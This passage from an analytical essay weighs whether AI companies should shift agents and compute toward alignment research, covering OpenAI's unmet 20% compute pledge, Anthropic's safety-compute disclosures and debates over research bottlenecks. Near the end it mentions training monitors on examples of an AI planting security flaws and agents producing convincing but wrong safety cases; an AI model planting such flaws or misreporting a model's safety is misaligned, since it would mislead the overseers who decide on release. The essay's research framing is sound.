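| 9 units, as in capabilities research | 50 units | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the company has moved half of everything, so its capabilities research runs at half its old pace whether or not it had surplus agents. By the earlier conversion, it is about 74 days behind after a year, compared with 15 days in the middle row. The zero in the top row doesn't count what the agents' chips could have done for capabilities experiments.

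The company could move only agents and leave all experiment compute where it is. Suppose its alignment research already uses 9 units of chips for experiments and 1 unit for agents, and needs them in about that proportion. Adding 5 units for agents would multiply the number of agents by six, but would raise alignment research effort by only 9% at σ = 0.5 and 20% at σ = 1. If the company instead moved 4.5 units for experiments and 0.5 for agents, alignment research effort would rise by 50%. A company in balance would lose about the same amount of capabilities research either way.

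So the case for moving agents in particular, rather than chips in general, depends on alignment needing fewer experiments per agent. The August study supports that, because at its ratio 5 units of agents and their experiments would take 6 to 8 units in total, or perhaps 10 after allowing for customer prices. The April study supports it less clearly, because at $4.60 of experiments per dollar of agents the total would be 28.

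Gan considers taking the extra chips from customers instead. In his model, new capabilities then arrive on the same dates as before, and early spending on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one percentage point more. These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. But a company could use customers' chips to avoid the dilemma if it were willing to give up revenue and didn't use those chips for capabilities experiments.

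### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

Hobbhahn points out that safety methods which depend on training a large model from start to finish may have to wait for compute, however much labour is available. Supporters of these methods would then need political backing inside the company just when everyone wants chips. The August test on Opus 4.8 partly answers this concern, because it changed a frontier model's behaviour with very little training, but it doesn't help with methods that must shape a model from the beginning.

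OpenAI's Superalignment team ran into the problem that Hobbhahn describes. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team was supposed to receive the 20% of compute that the company pledged that year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reports that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to that amount. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. It disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, in May 2024.

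One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever made clear how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%.

The team did publish an experiment in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, the problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to their agents. But Kahn's source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Two years later he co-wrote the April study at Anthropic, which describes alignment progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers". The two statements are about different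 companies and times, so both may be right. Alignment research can be short of researchers or of compute, and a company that supplies only agents may leave its alignment teams short of compute, as Leike's was.

### What companies disclose now

Anthropic says about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capabilities research when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute doesn't show the whole effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26%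 of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research relies more on human expertise.

The two percentages are weak evidence about premise 4. If the 12% refers to the chips that run agents, then agents' share of compute is a little over twice as large in safety research as in capabilities research. A company that uses 9 units of compute on experiments for each unit on agents in capabilities research would then use about 3.7 in safety research. Moving 5 units of agents to safety research would take about 23 units in total, including experiments. That is more than twice the total in the table's middle row but less than half the total in the bottom row. But if the 12% also includes experiments that agents launched, it shows only that AI does a larger part of the work in safety research, and this calculation doesn't hold.

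Staff numbers are even harder to find. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* asked the companies for them in March 2026 and got none, so it commissioned an outside estimate. The estimate found 373 people working full time on safety, about 3% of the more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low but didn't supply their own.

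Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish how much compute goes to capabilities research. In their examples, that share is 66% without an agreement to slow down and 20% with one. They think companies could game a simple version, but stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company could hide or invent a safety effort as large as the one Anthropic reported. An alignment team would also need to know how much of its compute was for experiments. Anthropic's published percentages and OpenAI's old promise didn't specify this.

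### Whether labour is what alignment lacks

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural, and that automating it depends on building institutional capacity. Some forecasters assume that more capable AI is enough to speed up alignment research, and expect most of the work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, a company that keeps its agents on capabilities until that period begins won't be able to put them to good use on alignment in time.

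There seems to be no published reply to the paper, but the Anthropic studies offer evidence for and against its argument. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, which suggests that extra labour would help at least one organisation now. But the August agents could start only after people had chosen the tests and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each test. Premise 4 requires only that the agents have some useful work to do, so it can be true even if the paper's argument is right. How much useful work they have probably depends on how much of this preparation a company has already done.

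Wehner forecasts that most capabilities research will speed up first, largely because its researchers can tell success from failure more easily. He gives capabilities areas an average of 7.5 out of 10 for this kind of feedback and safety areas 3.4. If the two had equally good feedback, their overall scores would be almost the same, at about 6.4. Better tests for alignment would therefore remove most of its disadvantage, if his weights are right.

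A commenter on the forecast doubted that capabilities research would keep its advantage. The commenter argued that once AI systems can do most tasks that take a week, researchers will need tests at least that long to measure further progress, while safety researchers could still learn a lot from short tests. Chen and colleagues expect nearly the reverse, because the hardest alignment failures may show up only over days of work. Both could happen, in which case capabilities and alignment experiments would both become longer and more expensive.

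Another commenter, Ben West, pointed out that quantity matters more than quality in some safety work. A thousand examples of an AI planting a security flaw in software can help to train a monitor, even if an expert would spot every one, whereas the same number of mediocre ideas for training a frontier model would be of little use. Wehner agreed, and thought this favoured monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities. A company could also use many ordinary agents for this kind of work without running many experiments.

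More labour could even do harm where nobody can check the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. Agents could then produce a convincing but wrong case that a model is safe, without meaning to deceive anyone, and the company might release the model because of it.

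Joe Carlsmith partly answers this in *Can we safely automate alignment research* by comparing much of alignment research to biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging each other's results. Companies will also want to automate those sciences, so they will have a commercial reason to get better at checking AI's work. But he is less optimistic about conceptual work, the kind agents could do with hardly any experiments.
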